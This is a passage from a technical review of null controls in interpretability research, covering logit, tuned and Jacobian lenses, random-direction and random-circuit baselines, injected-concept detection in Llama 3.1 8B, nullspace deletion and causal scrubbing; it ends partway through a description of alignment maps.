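A probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance, while a lens scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. The researcher then reads the highest-scoring tokens, usually at many layers and positions. This can reveal things that nobody thought to probe for, but it also lets the researcher decide what counts as a finding after seeing the tokens.

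### What each lens computes

A transformer makes its prediction by normalising the last layer's activation and multiplying it by an output matrix, W_U. Each row of this matrix is the *output vector* of one word. A word's score is the inner product of its output vector and the normalised activation, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. All three lenses apply this last step to an activation h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

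- Logit lens: W_U norm(h_ℓ)
- Tuned lens: W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)
- Jacobian lens: W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, has no parameters to fit. It assumes that a direction means the same thing at layer ℓ as at the last layer, which is more plausible for late layers than for early ones.

The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer. Its target is the model's own final prediction. If the model finally gives word t the probability p_t and the lens gives it q_t, training minimises the average over many texts of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

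KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p_t log(p_t / q_t).

The Jacobian lens is the newest. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate its matrix from derivatives instead of training it towards a prediction:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The derivative measures how much a very small change in the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes the last layer's activation at position t′. The average covers 1,000 texts and all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t. The lens therefore shows what an activation tends to make the model output, at the same position or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

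An invented example shows how the tuned and Jacobian lenses differ. Suppose one number in an activation, x, is 1 when the text is about France and 0 otherwise. Later layers set another number, y, to 1 whenever x is above 0.5, and y makes the model say "Paris". A tuned lens learns that y always equals x, so it shows "Paris" before the model has computed y. The derivative of y with respect to x is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the Jacobian lens does not show "Paris". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's request, explains the Jacobian lens's advantage similarly. Gurnee and colleagues also found that when a model works through a silent intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. However, as the example also shows, a Jacobian lens can miss anything that affects the output only by crossing a threshold.

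### Why a lens always returns words

The top word stands out even when the activation is pure noise. Each word's score is then roughly a random draw from a bell curve. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the highest score will on average be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the tenth highest about 3.7. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, softmax gives the top word a probability of roughly 0.9%, which is about 900 times the average.

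A random direction can also produce a list that looks coherent, because words with related meanings tend to have similar output vectors. A direction that favours "whale" will probably favour "whales" and "ocean" as well. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, recorded the top eight words at every layer and position of three models. In 30% to 37% of these lists, two of the words differed only in capital letters or a plural ending. Several related words in one list may be little better evidence than a single word.

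Searching through many lists makes chance matches more likely. For a 200-token prompt, a 60-layer model produces 12,000 lists, one for each layer at each token. If a researcher reads the top ten entries of each and would accept any of 50 words as a sign of deception, random lists drawn from a 100,000-token vocabulary would contain about 12,000 × 10 × 50 / 100,000 = 60 such words.

A vector always has a closest word, even when the match means almost nothing. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter that turns an image encoder's output into inputs for GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. For each image token, they then found the most similar word vector in the model's input vocabulary. The cosine similarity averaged 0.059, hardly better than the 0.057 for random vectors of the same length.

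The shape of the score distribution can help tell signal from noise. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a bell curve, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. It is high when a few words score far above the rest. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that it was near zero in the first third of the layers, where the Jacobian lens's lists are mostly uninterpretable, and higher after that. This check also needs a random-direction baseline, because output vectors of unequal length can produce heavy tails on their own.

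### Two ways to rank high without content

Researchers often score a lens by the rank it gives to the next token. A lens could do fairly well at this without using the activation. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, counted tokens in English Wikipedia using the vocabularies of four models. The ten most frequent tokens made up 23% to 25% of the text, and the 1,000 most frequent made up 60% to 65%. A fixed list of tokens in order of frequency would therefore have the next token in its top ten or top 1,000 at about those rates. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more, a median rank of a few hundred is not evidence that a lens uses the activation.

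GPT-2's last step adds a fixed bonus to each word's score, whatever the activation is, and this bonus tends to be larger for common words. A small, informal replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 found a correlation of 0.656 between the bonus and the logarithm of word frequency. Removing the bonus changed the median rank of the model's predicted word at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens.

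With or without the bonus, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because it is meant to show intermediate concepts more than the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that its top words almost never match the next word in early layers. But the replication also tested the next five words, which the Jacobian lens ought to predict well, and it did worse there too. The small sample of at most 150 texts is probably not the reason, since Nanda reports that Gurnee and colleagues got almost the same results from 10 texts as from 1,000. The logit lens may work unusually well on GPT-2.

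The replication also shows that a useless lens can score well on a rank metric. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in J_ℓ made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 test prompts, only nine different words ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Counting the distinct top words is an easy check that would catch this.

The second way to rank high is to have a long output vector. The score of word t is

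|u_t| × |h| × cos θ_t,

where u_t is its output vector, h is the transformed and normalised activation, and θ_t is the angle between them. Over random activations, a vector that is 30% longer gives scores that are 30% more spread out, so the word reaches both ends of the ranking more often. If 5% of a 100,000-word vocabulary had vectors 30% longer than the rest, those words would take about six of the top ten places.

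Nanda suggests that this could affect the finding that Claude seems to think in English. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer. If an English word and its Chinese equivalent have similar output vectors and the English vector is slightly longer, the lens will rank the English word higher whichever language the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the model answered "long" in Chinese. This shows that the directions affect the answer, but if the vectors for the two languages are similar, the swap would have changed the Chinese concept too.

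Dividing each score by the length of the word's vector removes this advantage. Wang and Reid did this when they analyzed Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, as it answered a question about Italy's former currency. They counted the English word "Italy" 344 times and the Chinese word 102 times. But the question was in English, so these counts are weak evidence of which language the model prefers.

### Do early layers guess common words, or does the tuned lens?

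Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to study how predictions develop in four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third at the last layer. They conclude that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it as they process the context.

The tuned lens itself could also be the source of the prediction it shows. If an activation contained no information about the next word, the lens would minimise the average KL divergence by outputting the average of the model's final predictions every time. Common words would therefore rank highest.

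Gupta and colleagues argue against this explanation. First, the average probability that the tuned lens gives each word matches the average at the last layer, so they conclude that the lens does not exaggerate common words. But a lens that ignored the activation and always output the last layer's averages would match them perfectly. Second, the lenses for all layers are trained the same way, yet common words dominate only in early layers. The same pattern would appear if the lens based its predictions on word frequency wherever the activation contained little information it could use.

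The third argument is stronger. They retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B after cutting the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. A lens that ignored the activation should have given "the" about a thousandth of its usual probability, but "the" was still the second most common top word in early layers. But they changed the weight of only one word. If words such as "a" and "this" have output vectors similar to that of "the", training the lens to favour them may have raised "the" as well.

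The first layer probably contains some information about the next word. When its guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens, the last layer's guess was the same about 20% of the time. A lens that always guessed one word would probably match less often, since even "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text. The information could be as simple as which words usually follow the current one.

The logit lens gives very different results in early layers, where its top-ranked words are mostly rare. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's inability to decode these layers, and note that rare words make up most of the vocabulary. Given that vocabulary, the lens would also return mostly rare words for a random direction. If two lenses give different words for an early layer, the difference may therefore reflect only what each returns when it cannot decode the activation.

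### The controls behind the Jacobian lens

At each layer, the rows of W_U J_ℓ give one direction per word. Beyond claiming that the lens returns sensible words, Gurnee and colleagues argue that combinations of a few of these directions hold the concepts that a model can report and reason with. They call the set of these combinations the J-space.

One control keeps the text the same and changes only the question before it. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the question asked for the next word, Sonnet 4.5 gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens's top ten. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a similar label appeared at three positions in the passage. Neither word frequency nor vector length can explain the difference, because both conditions use the same passage and look for the same words. Priming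 could, because the second question mentions parts of speech. In a related experiment, mentioning a concept made it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it did.

Another control is to shuffle the positions. Gurnee and colleagues measured how often the lens's top word stayed the same from one position to the next, then compared this with the rate after shuffling. A lens that returned the same filler everywhere would score just as high after the shuffle. The real rate was clearly higher than the shuffled rate in the middle layers but close to it in the first layers.

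The number of words active at once was estimated by rebuilding each activation from word directions, adding one at a time until the next improved the fit by less than a random direction would. The typical count was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the layers. The word directions explained at most 10% more of the variance than random directions did, so the lens does not capture most of the activation.

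The next experiment tested whether the model uses these words. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

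The "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at various depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which should not happen if it worked by changing the answer.

As a further control, the researchers built each concept's direction from average activations, without the lens, and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering through the word directions. This is good evidence that the word directions affect the model's answers, since the concept directions did not come from the lens.

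The evidence about where the J-space begins is less direct. Most of these measurements use the lens itself, so they cannot distinguish an empty early layer from one that the lens cannot read. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they mixed the input vectors of two countries and measured, without the lens, how close each layer's activation was to the activation for either country alone. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. About 38% of the way through the network, where the lens also starts to return meaningful words, the activation began to switch sharply from one country to the other.

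### What replicated on Qwen

Nanda and two co-workers fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 texts of 128 tokens each. They wrote new test prompts to suit the weaker model, so differences from the original results may come from the prompts as well as the model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping words | Weak effect in the expected direction |
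| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Similarity between layers | Similar bands of layers, but less distinct |
| Multilingual prompts and typos | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, which Nanda attributes to allowing only one correct answer |
| Two-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The team compared the English word for the intermediate concept with three other readouts. They used the answer word to check whether the lens was just anticipating the output, and the Chinese word for the intermediate concept to check whether English has a special role. They also read the English word with the logit lens to check whether the Jacobian adds anything.

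The comparison with the answer word undermines the result for two-step facts. If swapping "Paris" works better than swapping "France", the effect of "France" may come from its overlap with "Paris". Nanda thinks the facts were too easy and too many pairs were related in this way. This is plausible, but it should be tested with pairs that have less in common, such as "spider" and "8". He suggests that his team's mistakes or the weaker model may have caused the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

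For the readouts, the team used the harmonic mean of the right word's ranks across prompts. This gives most weight to the successes, so a lens can score well even if it fails on many prompts. If it ranks the right word first on one prompt and 1,000th on another, the harmonic mean is about 2, while the ordinary mean is 500.5.

Despite the failed experiments, Nanda accepts the original paper's main claims and its finding that the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens. He notes that the Jacobian lens's advantage in the paper's tests comes mostly from including later positions. A version limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, although the authors found this version more useful in earlier layers.

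Nanda's team also found that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. To check this, the team measured the tokens' base rate. They were much less common in Wikipedia articles but fairly common in ordinary chat, which makes it less certain that they signal ambiguity. Nanda calls this new finding preliminary.

### Dogs, cats and grass

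Lee and colleagues tested whether their adapter already gives GLM-5.2 the concept of a dog or whether the language model forms it over its layers. On pictures of a dog on grass, they compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" at each image patch. With the logit lens, "grass" scored higher almost everywhere in early layers, and "dog" began to score higher on patches showing the dog only in the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" scored higher on those patches from the early layers.

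A built-in preference for one of the words could produce either result. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test on six pictures of dogs and six of cats, and calculated

margin = share of dog patches where "dog" beats "cat" − share of cat patches where "dog" beats "cat".

A lens that always prefers "dog" gets a margin of 1 − 1 = 0. The Jacobian lens had a positive margin at every depth. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50 of 78, and its margin fell to zero near layer 25 and again near layer 42. Until about layer 45, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" even for the cat pictures. Without those pictures, a researcher could have mistaken this preference for recognition.

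Adding the Jacobian lens's "cat" direction to the tokens of a dog image also raised the score of "cat" above that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases. At the same strength, a random direction, the output vector for "cat", and the average difference between cat and dog activations each did so in at most one case.

These results did not hold for adapters for three smaller Qwen3 models. The Jacobian lens discriminated poorly, the logit lens was better in late layers, and steering changed at most one answer in 12. Yet the models correctly named the animals in the pictures. Lee and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the difference to size, because the models also differ in family and training.

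### Matched foils on looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. Wang and Reid repeated the Jacobian lens experiments on two of them, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, with the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B for comparison. In one experiment they asked each model to bring to mind a concept the text did not mention, then checked whether the concept appeared among the lens's top five words.

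It did so about 3% of the time in Ouro and 1% in the other two. These rates are well above a random word's 0.005% chance in a single list of 100,000 words, but Wang and Reid took the best rank over many layers and positions, which raises the rate for any word. They therefore ran the same search on matched foils, which were similar concepts they had not asked for. The rate for requested concepts was at most one percentage point higher than for the foils, and asking for them made no difference.

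Wang and Reid also found a false trend created by the lens. On Huginn, a Jacobian lens could only read activations from the last one or two repetitions before its target layer. When they used four target layers, the number of readable words grew with depth because later layers were closer to the targets. This made the model appear to accumulate content. Most of this growth disappeared when they put a target at the end of every repetition.

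Rebuilding activations from word directions also needs care, because the method almost always selects some words. On Qwen3.6-27B, 50 words explained only 4.3% of the variance on average. In layers with little to read, the method still chose words but gave them tiny weights, so Wang and Reid counted only words above a minimum weight. The chosen words overlapped little with the lens's top eight, and two of Wang and Reid's findings depended on which method they used.

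### Content that a lens misses

A word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal length and had the model continue it. The model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. The logit lens also missed content in the adapter experiment. A linear probe on the adapter's output separated objects from background with an AUROC of 0.96, at a depth where the logit lens could not reliably tell dogs from cats.

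A Jacobian lens can show a concept that is not affecting the current output if the concept's direction usually affects what the model says, because the matrix J_ℓ is an average over other texts. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the lens's top word at several layers. Wang and Reid argue that the lens cannot show such content because derivatives measure influence, but this seems too strong. The lens is more likely to miss concepts that rarely affect the output in any text, and those that have no single token. Models with a planted behaviour can serve as positive controls for such failures.

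A word can also appear without the model using it for the task at hand. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish.

### Designing a control for a lens

The most useful general control is to swap activations between prompts. In an invented example, a researcher has 200 prompts, each with a different hidden concept, and the lens ranks "spider" third on the prompt where "spider" is the hidden concept. If "spider" also ranks third or higher on 20 of the other 199 prompts, the p-value is (1 + 20) / 200, or about 0.1, so a rank of third out of 100,000 is unremarkable. The word has the same frequency and the same output vector on every prompt, so neither can explain a difference in its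 rank between prompts. If the researcher reports the best rank over all layers, they should also use the best rank over all layers for the other prompts.

This control does not rule out simple word association. The prompt about legs contains "webs", and the vector for "webs" may be close enough to that of "spider" to put "spider" on the list without any reasoning. Randomising the transformer's blocks while keeping its trained input and output vectors would test for this. The randomised network needs a new lens, because the old one was fitted to the original blocks. If "spider" still ranks high, the word vectors are enough to explain its rank.

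| Control | What it isolates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-only lens, which always returns the same words in order of frequency | The score available without reading the activation | Proposal. The GPT-2 replication removed the fixed bonus, and Gupta and colleagues reduced the weight of one word |
| Matched foil words of the same kind and similar frequency | A general preference for such words, and gains from searching | Wang and Reid and Lee and colleagues tried versions of this |
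| Activations swapped between prompts | Whether the word depends on this prompt | The full version is a proposal. *The Model Organism Lottery* tried a version that swaps models trained to have different quirks |
| Random directions of equal norm | What any direction of that size would produce | Gurnee and colleagues used random directions when counting active words, and Lee and colleagues when steering |
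| Lens fitted on an untrained model | What the architecture and any retained word vectors contribute | Proposal |

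## Controls for interventions: random directions, random circuits and flexible alignments

Probes and lenses only read activations. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the model runs and records how the output changes. This can show that the model uses some information, not just that a classifier can read it. But interventions need null controls too. A model's later layers learned to process activations from ordinary text, so a large enough change in almost any direction will alter the output. A changed output is weak evidence about the chosen direction until the researcher knows what other changes of the same size would do.

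### Random directions and what to match

The usual control is to repeat the intervention with many random directions and rank the real direction's effect among theirs, as in the Monte Carlo test. The comparison is fair only if the random directions match the real one in several ways.

For a small change v, an output score changes by about g · v, where g is the gradient of the score at that activation. If v has length s and points in a random direction in d dimensions, the typical size of the effect is

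s × |g| / √d.

For a small change of length s, the most effective direction has an effect of s × |g|, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the d-dimensional activation. When d is 4,096, this is 64 times larger than the typical effect of a random direction of the same length. The effect grows with s, so the lengths of the tested and random changes must match. Even when they do, a random direction is a weak comparison for small changes, because very little of its length lies along the directions that affect the output.

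| What to match | Why |
|---|---|
| Norm (length) | Longer changes have larger effects |
| Layer | Activations usually get longer with depth, so the same norm is a smaller relative change in later layers, and fewer layers remain to respond to it |
| Position | A change at the last token can affect the answer directly, but a change at an earlier token has to reach it through attention |
| Variance explained | Deleting a direction removes more if the activations vary more along it |
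| Number of dimensions | Deleting many directions at once does damage whichever they are |

Variance matters most when the intervention deletes a direction. If ŵ is a direction of length 1, the deletion replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.

In 128 dimensions, a random direction explains about 0.8% of the variance on average. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that most probe directions carried tens of times as much, so deleting an ordinary random direction would have removed far less variance than the real deletion. Jiang therefore also drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's, aiming for a match within 20%. Deleting any of these removed at most 0.4% of the model's accuracy above chance.

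This control may still have been too weak. Random directions very rarely have tens of times the average variance, and the procedure accepted worse matches when fewer than 200 candidates came within 20%. Drawing directions from a distribution with the same spread as the real activations, as Reblitz-Richardson did, would usually give closer matches.

### Asking a model whether its activations were changed

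Some interventions test whether a model can detect that its activations were changed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that frontier models can sometimes detect a concept injected into their activations. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tried a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. They added a direction for a concept, such as "betrayal", to the activations of one sentence. They asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence, and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO".

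Without an injection, the score for "YES" was 3.96 below the score for "NO". After Hahami and colleagues adjusted for this preference for "NO", detection accuracy was 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer.

The control used the same injections but asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest first-layer injections raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The injection therefore pushed the model towards "YES" whatever the question. The shift of 3.19 was too small to change the typical answer to the detection question, because it moved the difference between "YES" and "NO" from −3.96 to −0.77, which still favours "NO".

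Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with two tasks that a general push towards "YES" cannot solve:

- In the strength comparison, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. The best accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% by chance.
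- In the localisation task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Each sentence took a turn as the target. The best accuracy was 88%, compared with 10% by chance.

Both abilities were limited to injections in early layers. The localisation figure is the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, but picking the best cannot explain it. With 500 guesses per combination, the best of 77 combinations performing at chance should reach only about 13%.

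The model might name whichever sentence attracts the most attention, regardless of the question, which would still be a simpler explanation than introspection. When Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 in a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the injected sentence. A researcher could test this explanation by asking which sentence mentions a planet when none of them does. If the model still named the injected sentence, its success would not be evidence that it was reporting on its own state.

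The tasks also lacked a random-direction control. The model might locate a random direction of the same length just as easily, which would mean it was detecting a disturbance rather than a concept. Hahami and colleagues attribute the ability to general-purpose attention rather than to circuits specialised for introspection. Their negative result for the yes-or-no question applies only to the model they tested. Lindsey, who also reported using baseline questions, still found detection in larger models.

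### Deleting one direction does not delete the information

Researchers often test whether a model needs some information by deleting the direction that a probe found for it and measuring whether the model's accuracy falls. Jiang argues that the result isn't reliable evidence either way, because the information usually survives the deletion. Researchers can check whether it has survived by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion.

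Jiang trained five kinds of small network, including a transformer and Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention), on three tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of bits and reports at each step whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it reports how many brackets are open. In the third task, it combines a series of permutations. After the deletion, a new probe on the transformer's first layer still read Dyck depth with 100% accuracy, and a new probe on Mamba's last layer read Parity with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 98.7% before. The probe's accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

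Jiang explains this with an activation of two numbers. Suppose it holds a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second number. The model fails if its later layers read the first number, but its output doesn't change if they read the second. The activation still contains y in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model could work without y.

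A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. Jiang stopped when no linear probe beat chance or after deleting 100 directions. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four runs. A drop of 1 means the network's accuracy fell to chance.

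| Task and network | Layer | Directions deleted | Drop, probe directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | Last | 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | Last | 72 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Dyck, transformer | First | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Dyck, transformer | First | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On Parity and the permutation task, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which made the information look unimportant. Deleting the larger subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% for nine of the ten combinations of network and task. An appendix gives larger one-direction drops for two networks on Parity, 19% and 32%, so the contrast may be less sharp. The random control is necessary because deleting 100 of 128 directions removes more than half of the transformer's performance on Dyck even when the directions are random (last row).

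The Parity results are less informative than they look, because most of the networks were tested at their last layer and the probe's target was the answer to the task. Only a normalisation step and a linear output layer normally come after the last layer, so a network with no linear information left about the answer can hardly answer correctly. In one Mamba run, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4% after 23 deletions, yet the network lost no accuracy. Normalisation is not linear, so it may have let the output layer recover the answer. The Dyck result for the transformer's first layer is better evidence, because three more layers follow.

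Jiang matched the random subspaces to the deleted ones in number of dimensions but not in variance. Deleting an unrelated property with the same procedure would be a stricter control. The deletion was also incomplete in two larger pretrained models. Only 4 of 16 runs reduced probe accuracy to chance within 256 directions, so a new probe could usually still recover some of the information.

### Random circuits as a reference

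A circuit that reproduces most of a model's performance is impressive only if other subsets of the model do much worse. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They treated a model as a graph whose edges carry the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward blocks to later heads and blocks, and a circuit as a subset of those edges.

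To run a circuit alone, Shi and colleagues replaced the values on the edges outside it. For most of the natural circuits, they used values from a similar prompt with the key words changed. For example, the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The altered prompt changes 1973 to 1901, which leaves the answer almost unconstrained. For the induction circuit, they used zeros.

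Two of the six circuits served as positive controls. They came from Tracr, a program that compiles code into a transformer, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four came from trained models:

- The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".
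- The greater-than circuit completes the date ranges.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Shi and colleagues began with three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on roughly half the inputs. In the independence test, the model's scores without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. In the minimality test, removing any edge from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a useless edge. They measured the effect of removing a useless edge by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the added edges, and they repeated this at least 1,000 times.

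| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stood out from the useless ones. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so even a circuit that is always only very slightly worse will fail. A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

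They then compared each natural circuit with random circuits, which they built by adding random walks from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. They tested whether the published circuit was closer to the full model's behaviour than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance threshold of 0.05, it had to beat at least 96 of them.

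The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits that were 30% of the size of the full model, and the IOI and greater-than circuits outperformed random circuits that were 90% of its size. These results are weaker than they sound, because even very large random circuits would usually lack something essential. Suppose that a task needs 50 particular edges and that a random circuit includes each edge independently with probability 0.9. The random circuit would contain all 50 with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

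Outperforming random circuits also does not show that every part of a circuit is necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

Removing a circuit gave less consistent results. For all four natural circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from anywhere, removing the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more damaging than removing a random one. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing everything, but only when the replacement values came from altered prompts. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives the model's normal output for the altered prompt, while replacing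 only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

### Two circuits that both win

Even a circuit that beats every random circuit may not be the only explanation. Suppose that an input X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that a network has 1,000 components. Components A and B each copy X, and the other 998 have no effect on the output. The output is

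Y = A or B,

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network therefore always outputs X.

To test the claim that A alone is the circuit, a researcher sets every other component to 0. Then Y = A = X, so accuracy is 100%. As controls, the researcher draws 100 random circuits of one component each. A circuit that contains neither A nor B always outputs 0 and is right half the time. The probability that all 100 miss both A and B is 0.998^100, or about 82%. In that case A beats every random circuit, with a p-value of 1/101. But B alone would have produced the same result, so the test cannot show that A is the only circuit.

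Removing components is also inconclusive. Setting A to 0 leaves Y = B = X, so A looks unnecessary, and the same is true of B. Accuracy falls to 50% only if the researcher removes both.

Replacing a removed component with its value from a random input is more informative than replacing it with 0. If the researcher keeps A and replaces B with its value from a random input, the output is wrong when X is 0 and the replacement is 1, which happens a quarter of the time. A and B each score 75% alone and 100% together, which shows that A is not the whole circuit. The scores don't show how A and B combine, because each would also score 75% alone if the output were "A and B". To distinguish the two cases, the researcher would have to look at which inputs fail, since the errors with "A and B" would occur when X is 1.

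With a real model, a researcher can exclude the components of the first circuit and repeat the search. If the second search finds another circuit that works equally well, the first one is not unique.

### The reference value in causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a researcher's hypothesis about which components of a model matter and what information each one carries. It replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. For example, if a component supposedly carries only whether a sentence is a question, the method can replace its activation on one question with its activation on any other question. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average loss should stay about the same.

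To express the result as a percentage, Chan and colleagues needed a reference value for a hypothesis that explains nothing. They kept the model's outputs but shuffled which correct label went with which output, then calculated the loss. The score is

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements and L_model is the model's normal loss. A hypothesis that inputs and outputs are unrelated recovers 0%, and a perfect one should recover 100%.

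This reference can be easy to beat. A confident model scored against shuffled labels makes many confident mistakes, so L_shuffled is higher than the loss from always predicting the base rate. In one experiment, a small transformer classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and one hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, with a scrubbed loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, always giving a 26% probability of "balanced" would have produced a loss of only 0.573. If the model's normal loss was close to zero, L_shuffled was about 4.4, and this constant prediction would have recovered about 87%.

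Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled reference because they wanted to explain the guesses the model makes, and shuffling preserves the confidence of those guesses. That is a reasonable choice, but 72% does not mean 72% of the model's ability. Also reporting the loss of a constant guess would make this clear. The score also compares average losses, so errors that raise the loss on some inputs can cancel errors that lower it on others.

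### Alignment maps that can match any algorithm

In some intervention studies, the researcher trains a function to find the relevant part of an activation. As with probes, a flexible enough function can produce the result by itself.

These studies use a framework called causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm, on this view, if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network have the same effect. For example, one simple algorithm for IOI first determines whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. It then outputs the name that did not appear a second time. To test whether a model has a variable for the order, the researcher takes these steps:

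1. Pass the activation h through an invertible function φ, called an alignment map.
2. Replace the part of φ(h) assigned to the variable with the same part from another sentence.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation, and let the model continue.
4. Check whether the model's output matches what the algorithm would output after the same swap.

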